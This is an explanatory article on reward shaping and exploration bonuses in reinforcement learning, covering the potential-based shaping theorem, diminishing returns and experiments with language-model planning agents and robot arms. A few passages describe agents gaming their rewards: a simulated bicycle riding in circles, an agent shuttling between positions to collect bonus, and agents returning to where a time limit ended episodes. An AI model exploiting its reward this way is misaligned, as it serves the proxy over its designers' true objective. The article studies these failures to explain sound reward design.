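# Diminishing returns from reward shaping and exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning

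## Rewards, added rewards and what diminishing returns means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, solve mathematics problems and write code. The reward is a number, and designers decide what earns it. The obvious choice is to give a point for success and nothing otherwise, but this often leaves the program with almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for visible progress or for reaching situations that are new to the program. Some of these additions have let programs learn tasks they had failed to learn without them. Others have helped little, and a few have made the results worse.

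### Agents, returns and values

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the agent picks an action based on the environment's current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. In a maze, the state is the square on which the agent stands, and the actions are the four directions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Turn right at every junction" is a policy. An episode in the maze is one walk from the start to the exit.

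Most agents weigh early reward more heavily than late reward. They multiply a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1, and the sum of these products is the discounted return. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments, uses a maze in which reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.99. The trained agent reaches the exit in 15 to 17 steps, for a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. An agent that takes 200 steps to reach the exit gets about 0.13.

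The value function V(s) is the discounted return the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. Suppose that at some junction the exit lies 10 steps to the right and 50 steps to the left. If the agent walks straight to the exit after turning, the Q-value of "right" is about 0.9 and that of "left" is about 0.6. An agent with correct Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. Many learning algorithms therefore estimate Q-values from experience.

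### Why sparse reward is hard

The maze has a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step. (A dense reward gives a signal at most steps.) This is a minor problem in a small maze, because an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the exit. A lock with two buttons that opens only after 20 correct presses in a row, where a single wrong press ends the attempt, is much harder. Random play opens it with probability 1/2^20, or about once in a million attempts. With ten more presses, that falls to about once in a billion. Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, whether it fails at the first press or the nineteenth, so all the estimated Q-values are equal and the agent has no reason to prefer either button at any step.

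The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyzes this "combination lock" for any number of steps H. An agent that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen needs on the order of 2^H episodes. The monograph also notes that random exploration has reasonable guarantees when each episode consists of one decision. The number of episodes grows exponentially in the combination lock because the agent must make many correct decisions in a row before it receives any reward.

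### Cheap randomness, shaping and bonuses

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest exploration rule. The agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. A related method, the entropy bonus, adds a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. Entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. With two actions, it is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50% and 0.06 when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. The bonus makes the agent slower to settle on one action for good.

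Both rules are very easy to add. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes them as undirected exploration, because they make behaviour random without using any record of where the agent has already been. The survey cites early work in which simple random exploration was enough for tasks with few states, so these rules are the natural baseline for more elaborate methods. They are useless on the lock, because random presses fail there and an entropy bonus only keeps the presses random.

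Designers who want more than this add a second term to the reward:

r = r_task + β · r_bonus

Here r_task is the task reward, the one that comes with the task, and β is the weight on the addition. The added term can be a shaping reward, which guides the agent towards the goal. Someone who can hear the tumblers fall could pay the agent a little for each correct press. An agent that remembered which presses paid would then open the lock after at most 20 failures, one for each position. The catch is that the designer has to be able to recognise progress, and a poor measure of progress can lead the agent somewhere else entirely. (One family of shaping rewards, computed from a number or "potential" for each state, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.)

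The added term can also be an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for states that are novel or that the agent predicts poorly. This bonus can be added without knowing the combination. If the agent can observe its progress, each correct press takes it to a position it has rarely visited, where the high bonus gives it a reason to return and try the next press. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. As *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes, methods differ mainly in what they measure, with some rewarding errors in the agent's predictions and others rewarding states it has not yet visited in the current episode.

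In theory the gain can be enormous. The monograph on foundations proves that when states and actions are few, suitable bonuses computed from past visits reduce the experience needed for learning from exponential to polynomial in the number of steps. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a noisier lock, where one action in ten had the opposite effect and the agent's observations included random digits. On the longer locks, PPO alone never collected any reward. With a novelty bonus, it did so after many episodes. Theorists designed the lock to defeat random exploration, so this result is weak evidence of how often a bonus will matter in tasks that weren't designed that way.

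Much of the trouble comes from choosing the weight β. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers typically fix it and tune it by hand, although it can strongly affect learning and the right value may vary with the task, the stage of training and even the state. If β is too low, the agent behaves as if there were no bonus, but if it is so high that every new square of the maze adds 0.1, ten unexplored squares are worth as much as the exit. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a novelty bonus can change which policy is optimal unless a correction is made. One remedy is to shrink the weight during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the weight as a function of time for this reason, and warns that a bonus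 that persists may pull the final policy away from the best one.

### How language models learn from reward

Developers train language models by reward in much the same way, with a question in place of the maze and a whole written answer in place of the walk. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up for mathematics. The model writes 16 answers to each question, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm compares that score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Many versions then divide these differences by the spread of scores in the group. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward is verifiable when an automatic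 check produces the score, for instance by comparing the answer with the known one. The difficulty of the lock also arises here, because the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. *F-GRPO* (2026) observes that a group whose answers all score the same gives no learning signal, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the answers were wrong.

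### Three versions of diminishing returns

In economics, diminishing returns means that each further unit of one input, with the other inputs held fixed, adds less output than the unit before. In reinforcement learning, the input is work on the reward, and the output is performance on the true objective, which is what the designers want. This performance must be measured separately from the reward used in training, because an agent with an exploration bonus can collect more total reward than one without it and still be no better at the task. The marginal gain is the improvement on the true objective from one more change or one more unit of effort, and diminishing returns means that this gain falls.

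People use "diminishing returns" for at least three different things. The first is smaller gains from raising β, the weight on the added reward, while keeping the same method. Going from no bonus to a small one may greatly improve results, while doubling it after that may do nothing. The second is smaller gains from replacing one method with a newer one. The first novelty bonus might let an agent learn a game it couldn't learn before, while its successor improves results by a few per cent. The third is smaller gains from training longer on the same reward. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. For example, a bonus that stops helping at high weights may still have a much better successor.

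For longer training there is a usable formula. Khatri and colleagues, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, fitted the share of correct answers on questions held back from training with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computing spent, R₀ the starting score, A the plateau that the curve approaches, C_mid the amount of computing that yields half the total gain, and B the steepness. Take B = 1 for simplicity. At C_mid the model has made 50% of its possible gain; twice that computing brings it to 67%, four times to 80%, eight times to 89%. Successive doublings thus buy 17, 13 and 9 points, and each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. The curve can only flatten, never turn down. It therefore cannot describe over-optimisation, in which further training on a proxy reward (a stand-in for the true objective) makes the true objective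 worse.

Performance that levels off should be described differently from performance that falls. Suppose that four equal increases in effort take the true objective from 40 to 60, 68, 68 and 61, for gains of 20, 8, 0 and −7. Only the drop in gain from 20 to 8 is diminishing returns in the economist's strict sense, and a gain of 8 may still easily justify the effort. The third increase is wasted, and the fourth does harm, so the designer should undo it.

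A curve can also go flat for several reasons, so a plateau alone does not show that the reward is to blame. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe levelled off at 0.61, well below the maximum of 1, which means every answer is correct. The task alone did not determine this plateau, since calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted value from 0.52 to 0.61 with no change to the reward. The starting model matters too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted plateaus from 0.12 to 0.47 for ten runs of a very small model. The plateaus were higher for models that had learned more from text before reinforcement learning began. Only the smallest models trained long enough to flatten, so this pattern may not hold at larger sizes.

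At other times the test can no longer measure improvement well. If every method scores 98 out of 100, even a real improvement can barely raise the score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, and stagnated when they are indistinguishable but well below it. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. That figure needs some care, because their index measures how tightly the top scores cluster and can be high even when those scores are low. They acknowledge that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

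### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The marginal gain from an added reward is the difference between the results of two experiments, one with the reward and one without it. The comparison is only meaningful if everything else is the same, including the learning algorithm. If a new bonus is introduced along with a better algorithm, we can't tell which of them caused the improvement.

Tuning effort has to match too. Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as β that someone chooses before training, and researchers know their own method far better than its rivals. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, a supposedly new algorithm appeared to be much better than DQN, a standard one, on a simulated landing task called Lunar Lander. They then retuned DQN for the task, and its performance improved greatly. At a minimum, they recommend trying the same number of configurations for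 each method, such as six values for a method with one hyperparameter, or three values of one and two of the other for a method with two. Even that can mislead if the number is small. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), most of the improvement on continuous-control tasks came within 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the ranking of the algorithms kept changing after scores had begun to level off.

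Changing the amount of training data can reverse the ranking of algorithms. Researchers test agents on Atari video games for anywhere from 100,000 to 200 million steps, and Patterson and colleagues report that shortening the experiments dramatically changes which algorithms perform best. Khatri and colleagues found a similar effect with language models, where methods that look better with a small amount of compute can be worse with a large amount.

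Results also depend on luck. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different results. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an experiment that ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves seemed to come from two different algorithms. Seeds can also bias a comparison. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) calls it unfair to report a new method's results on the seeds used to tune it and the baselines' results on new seeds.

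The problem is worst where gains are small. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to search for better learning algorithms. When the search started from strong existing algorithms, six of its nine gains on simulated walking and running tasks were smaller than the combined spread between seeds. With only three seeds per task, gains that small are hard to tell from zero. More runs would help, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.

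## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on safe shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The program was unlikely to reach the goal by chance, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. On each lap it received reward while heading towards the goal and no penalty while heading away.

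The learning algorithm had worked correctly, because circling was the better policy under that reward. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the end. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so an agent that shuttles between two positions gains 1 on every round trip. Without discounting, after a little over a hundred round trips it has collected more reward than an agent that goes straight to the goal, and it can carry on for ever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, a round trip gives −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

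### Why differences of potentials are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the cyclist, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal, so that places nearer the goal have a higher potential. The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

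To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so a policy that falls 5 short of the best one without shaping still falls 5 short with it.

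If state A has potential 0, state B has potential 10, and γ is 0.9, then moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 0.9 · 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back earns 0.9 · 0 − 10 = −10. The second reward comes a step later and is discounted by 0.9, so the loop is worth 9 + 0.9 · (−10) = 0. Without the γ in the formula, the shaping reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The two rewards would then be 10 and −10, and the loop would be worth 10 − 0.9 · 10 = 1. The agent could collect that gain again and again, like the cyclist.

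In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change to it "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. So for any shaping reward of a different form, there is some environment in which it leads the agent to a worse policy, but it may be harmless in the environment the designer actually has. On a one-way street with no room to turn round, for example, rewarding the cyclist only for progress would have done no harm. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, no other form is guaranteed to be safe for all transition dynamics, but a designer who knows more about the task can use a wider range of rewards.

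### A head start with a ceiling

The theorem guarantees that the shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that the agent will find that policy sooner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied how the shaping reward affects Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, Q-learning moves one entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping reward, but all its entries for state s start at Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that the two tables change by the same amount at every step.

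In the loop between A and B, suppose that the task reward is zero and that each update covers half the distance to its target. When the shaped learner moves from A to B, it receives 9, and its Q-value for that move rises from 0 to 4.5. The other learner receives nothing, but its Q-values at B are 10, so its target is 0.9 · 10 = 9 and its Q-value for the move also rises from 0 to 4.5. The two learners' Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values within a state, as an epsilon-greedy agent does, behaves identically in both cases. For tasks with a discrete set of states, Wiewiora advised setting the initial Q-values instead of changing the reward.

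Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a head start by supplying a first guess at the value of each state, which experience gradually corrects. Designers can make good guesses in simple ways. In one test by Ng and colleagues, which Klassen describes, an agent crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and its moves went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. They estimated the remaining penalty as the agent's distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 steps away had a potential of −10. When the agent had to collect four flags on the way, they based the estimate on how many it already had.

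The best possible guess is V*, the return from each state under the best policy. If Φ equals V*, the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is zero. The best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and any worse action has less, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward. It no longer has to search for distant rewards and only needs to try the actions in each state and keep the best one. Shaping can save no more than the whole search. If learning takes 100,000 episodes without shaping and 5,000 with a rough potential, even a perfect potential can save at most 5,000 more.

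The gain from shaping also depends on when you measure it. If the shaped and unshaped agents both end up with the best policy, shaping improves scores only before the end of training. But if the unshaped agent never finds the goal in the time available, the same speedup can account for the shaped agent's entire score.

A poor potential can delay learning, even though the theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping is equivalent to setting the initial Q-values, and Wiewiora points to earlier work on how these values affect tasks where the agent must reach a goal. If they are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic initial values keep it polynomial, at least when actions have predictable effects.

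### How much time shaping can save

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, tried to explain the size of the saving with what they called the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead to tell from the rewards which action is best now. For the previous section's 20-press lock, the horizon is 20 if only opening the lock earns a reward and 1 if every correct press does.

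They designed an algorithm that tries every action sequence as long as the horizon, fixes the best first action for the current state, then repeats this for the next state. Its learning time is polynomial in the size of the "critical region", the states that matter to a near-optimal policy, and doesn't depend on the number of other states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. For the first press of the lock, there are about a million sequences to compare with a horizon of 20, 1,024 with 10, 32 with 5, and 2 with 1. Shortening the horizon from 20 to 10 removes more than a million sequences, while going from 10 to 5 removes 992 and going from 5 to 1 removes only 30, so most of the benefit in this model comes from making a very distant reward moderately distant.

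Laud and DeJong also tested a simulated two-legged walker, which had about 30 actions per episode to walk as far as it could. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work and varied how often the agent received it. When they delayed the reward, they gave the agent its average over the interval. The agent used ordinary Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, and each result is an average of ten runs.

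| When the shaping reward arrived | Episodes until the average distance reached 11 m | Episodes saved compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7,000 | |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Every action | 1,400 | 1,300 |

Each change saved fewer episodes than the one before but removed a larger share of the remaining training time (36%, then 40%, then 48%), so the returns diminish only when measured in episodes saved. The drop is also far from exponential, unsurprisingly, because Q-learning doesn't compare every plan as their algorithm does. The fivefold speed-up shows what good shaping can do, but it is weak evidence about typical shaping because the shaping reward they started from already worked well. Frequent reward shortens the horizon only if it favours the right action, and the circling cyclist's frequent reward did not.

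Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measured the benefit of shaping by the states it lets an agent ignore. They observed that even the best general exploration method must visit every state in the worst case, whereas a designer often knows that much of the environment is irrelevant. Their algorithm multiplies an exploration bonus by Ṽ, the designer's estimate of each state's optimal value, rather than using Ṽ as a potential. The agent therefore spends less time on states where Ṽ is low. The algorithm also caps the agent's own value estimates at a multiple c of Ṽ.

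Their guarantee assumes that the optimal value of a state never exceeds c times its estimate Ṽ, for some c of at least 1, which the algorithm can find during training. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that no state occurs at two different steps of an episode, that the number of states is finite, and that the reward function is known. Under these conditions, they bound the regret, the total reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. One part of the bound depends on the quality of Ṽ and grows with log T. The other part grows with √T, as in ordinary exploration, but counts only the states that the algorithm can't rule out using Ṽ. Between 100 and 10,000 episodes, √T grows tenfold while log T doubles, so ruling out states matters most in long training. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze, and a good estimate lets it rule out the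 half that doesn't contain the goal.

This explains why designers' knowledge helps, but only in a narrow case. No c satisfies the assumption if the estimate gives zero to even one state from which the agent could still earn reward. The result is also an upper limit on the loss, so a smaller limit does not prove that the agent learns faster by the same factor. It also doesn't describe what most designers do. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write rewards by hand, at the risk of changing the best policy.

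### Endings and constants

The telescoping sum leaves the term γ^T Φ(s_T), which vanishes when a task never ends. Most training uses episodes that end, and in those the term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state with potential 0. If γ is 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the ending with no reward and 100 + 9 = 109 for the better one. The agent prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as it always is in normal use.

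The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Adding the same constant to every state's potential can also determine whether an agent learns at all within the time it has, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This happens even though the constant should not matter in a task without endings, where it shifts every policy's return equally. When the agent first tries an action, it updates that action's Q-value and leaves the untried actions at their initial value. If the shaped reward is above (1 − γ) times the initial value, the action now looks better than the untried ones, and the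 agent repeats it. If the reward is below that threshold, the agent avoids the action. The added constant changes the reward for every ordinary step, so it can push good steps below the threshold or bad steps above it.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where only the goal paid a reward, with γ at 0.95 and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. They started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1. The agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the potential was shifted to change the reward per step by −0.05, 0 or 0.05, respectively. With the other shifts its performance did not improve, although the potential still ranked every square correctly.

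The next experiments used DQN, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and averaged ten training runs for each shift. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 per step. Shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while positive shifts left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent must rock a car back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses 1 per step. It solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1 per step, and 1, which cancels the penalty, worked best. Both tasks are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Still, if shaping with one potential brings no gain, the same potential with a different shift might.

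The shift can also conflict with the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift lowered all other potentials by about 20, which added about 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some agents learned to return to the place where the time limit had stopped them before, and they never reached the goal in the time available.

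Even progress can earn a negative shaping reward. With γ at 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 11 earns 0.9 · 11 − 10 = −0.1. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some steps a reward with the wrong sign, and they use exponentially growing potentials to make such steps rarer. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best policy and not the order in which an agent tries things.

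### Corrected bonuses and machine-made potentials

Exploration bonuses don't fit the formula F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because they depend on what the agent has seen. Several methods make them safe by adding the bonus and subtracting it later. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods with a widely used novelty bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

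One method subtracts the episode's total bonus at the last step. Because later rewards are discounted more, the subtraction has to be much larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the subtraction is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonus. Agents trained this way never earned any task reward. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked better but still scored significantly below the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues also tried fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Those agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus neared zero, and never recovered.

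Their own method changes the bonus only when it would alter which action is best. It checks each action using the agent's current value estimates, lowering the bonus until a worse action is no longer attractive and raising it when it makes a good action look bad. The total bonus can then depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods rule out. This is possible because the correction uses information about the particular task, while the second half of Ng and colleagues' theorem concerns rewards that must be safe in every environment. The method's proof assumes that training settles on a policy that no small change would improve.

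All three variants of the method scored above the plain bonus, but Forbes and colleagues report a significant difference only for the one that introduces the correction gradually (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). This is modest evidence. They ran the plain bonus only at its default weight, which they suspect is too high because halving it made their own method learn faster. A plain bonus with a better weight might have closed part of the gap.

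Programs can also build the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) start with a one-sentence description of a task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compares pairs of pictures from training and picks the one closer to the goal. A second network learns from these choices to score each picture, and the score, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, becomes the potential. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so it remains worthwhile.

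The potential changes as the network learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that the telescoping argument still works if the same potential is used on arriving in a state and on leaving it. Müller and Kudenko, however, recalculate the rewards of stored experiences whenever the potential changes. Each version of the potential is then safe on its own, but the agent faces a series of slightly different tasks, and the theory doesn't establish how well it will learn from them.

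In the five tasks of the main comparison, with five runs each, agents trained with the potential learned faster than agents with the sparse reward alone, and in one task they overtook agents with a dense reward written by hand. The researchers also tried adding a learned score directly to the reward, without turning it into a potential. This helped in two tasks and hindered learning good policies in the other three. The contrast is good practical support for the theorem, because both methods learned from a vision-language model that was often wrong. Across seven tasks, the model's choices were correct between 48% and 75% of the time, while always picking the same side would score 49.5%. In the two tasks where its accuracy was near chance, the potential brought only a slight improvement.

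Another test makes the source of the gains less clear. For a door-opening task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with correct ones, then flipped a chosen share of them. Learning sped up once at least 60% of the answers were right. But even agents whose answers were all wrong did better than agents with the sparse reward after a slow start. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may make exploration more efficient even when it points away from the goal. If so, part of the benefit doesn't depend on the quality of the potential, and better answers can't increase that part.

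Collecting more than 10 answers per round also brought little improvement. They tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 comparisons in each round of labelling, and 5 gave the worst results in all four tasks tested. Between 10 and 40, the learning curves hardly differed and levelled off at the same scores.

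## Dense rewards against sparse ones in planning agents and robots

Potential-based rewards provably preserve the optimal policy, but most designers simply reward partial success and hope that it helps. One way to check is to train the same model several times, changing only the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that plan trips.

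### Partial credit for a travel plan

In their test, TravelPlanner, a model receives a request such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. It looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights with six search tools, then writes an itinerary. A program applies two sets of checks. The first set contains eight commonsense rules, which forbid, for example, eating at the same restaurant twice or inventing a hotel. The second contains up to five checks on the traveller's own demands, such as the budget or room type. For each set, the program reports the share of checks passed and a pass mark, which is 1 if the plan passes every check and 0 otherwise. A plan succeeds only if both pass marks are 1. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model than the ones in the experiment, produced a successful plan for 11.8% of requests.

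Wu and colleagues compared four rewards:

- SUM adds up all the scores, so every further check passed earns something.
- MACRO adds the two pass marks and a point for success, so a plan earns 0, 1 or 3.
- SUCCESS is 1 for a successful plan and 0 for any other.
- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training requests, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

All four rewards arrive only when the plan is finished. "Dense" here means that plans of different quality earn different amounts, not that the model receives reward at most steps.

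The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate 1,198 successful plans from a stronger model. It then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 other requests, writing eight plans for each. The table shows the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test requests and the average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the models answered with a Wikipedia search tool.

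| Reward | Trips, 1.5B | Trips, 3B | Trips, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

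Reinforcement learning with the sparse reward alone raised the three models' success rates on trips by 27, 34 and 41 points. The best of the other rewards added another 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that larger ones do best with SUM, and that the sparse reward is never the best choice. The table supports these conclusions only weakly, because it gives one figure per configuration, with no spread between seeds, and a test of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 1.1-point lead at the smallest size could easily be due to chance. The widest gap is at 7B, where CURRICULUM finished 5.8 points behind SUM and two of the three rewards with partial credit did worse than SUCCESS.

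Partial credit improved performance on the checks it rewarded. At 3B, the model trained with SUM passed 97.6% of the commonsense checks, compared with 90.6% for the one trained with SUCCESS, but their success rates were nearly the same, at 47.0% and 46.6%.

Imitation probably explains why the sparse reward did so well. Before imitation, the three models succeeded on at most 0.1% of requests, so nearly every group of eight plans would have scored all zeros and given the model nothing to learn from. After imitation, if all requests were equally hard, at least one of the eight plans would succeed for about 44% of requests at 1.5B, 65% at 3B and 83% at 7B. The experiment therefore measures what partial credit adds after demonstrations have removed most of the difficulty, and doesn't measure how much it would help a model that never succeeds.

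The choice of training requests mattered much more than the choice of reward. With CURRICULUM at 3B, training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests produced 49.9% success, compared with 25.9% for hard requests alone, although both runs gave partial credit. Doubling the mixture from 1,000 to 2,000 requests with the same number of updates added only 0.9 points, and accuracy on the factual questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%. Extra exploration showed a pattern similar to the one claimed for rewards. An algorithm that branches into new attempts wherever the model is uncertain raised success from 30.1% to 37.5% at 1.5B, but lowered it from 62.8% to 58.3% at 7B while using about 50% more compute.

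On the factual questions, the 7B model trained with SUM fell 5.2 points below its starting level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overly dense rewards, which they think tie the model too closely to travel planning. But the model trained with SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lost 3.2 points, while the one trained with MACRO, which is between the two in density, gained 1.0. Density alone can't explain that order. Choosing the reward by its travel-planning score would have produced the worst of the four trained models on factual questions at both 1.5B and 7B.

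### Fading out the reward for progress

A robot that has to put several objects away faces a similar problem if it is rewarded only for the finished job. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for progress on ten long tasks with a simulated robot arm. They started with a policy trained on fewer demonstrations than in their main experiments. A separate network used recent images and movements to estimate which subtask the robot was on and how much of it was complete. The researchers used these estimates to compute a potential, roughly the share of the whole job completed. A robot halfway through the third of four subtasks has a potential of about 2.5/4, or 0.63.

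They also changed the learning algorithm. With standard PPO, if the robot puts away the first object and drops the second, the failure counts against all the earlier actions, including the ones that worked. The modified algorithm reduces this effect to 30% of its size wherever it passes from a failed subtask back to a completed one.

| Reward | Success with PPO | Success with the modified algorithm |
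|---|---|---|
| Finished job only | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| Each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| Progress, constant weight | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| Progress, fading weight | not tested | 89.6% |

With 50 attempts at each of the ten tasks, one success adds 0.2 percentage points to the average success rate. The modified algorithm alone produced 48 more successes in 500 attempts. Rewarding progress added 18 more with PPO but only 6 more with the modified algorithm. The two improvements overlap because both help the learner identify which actions worked, so making one leaves less for the other to improve.

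Zhang and colleagues argue that dense reward speeds up learning while success is rare but may later steer the policy away from completing the task, so they reduce its weight linearly during training. This produced three more successes out of 500 than a constant weight did, a difference too small to show which approach is better.

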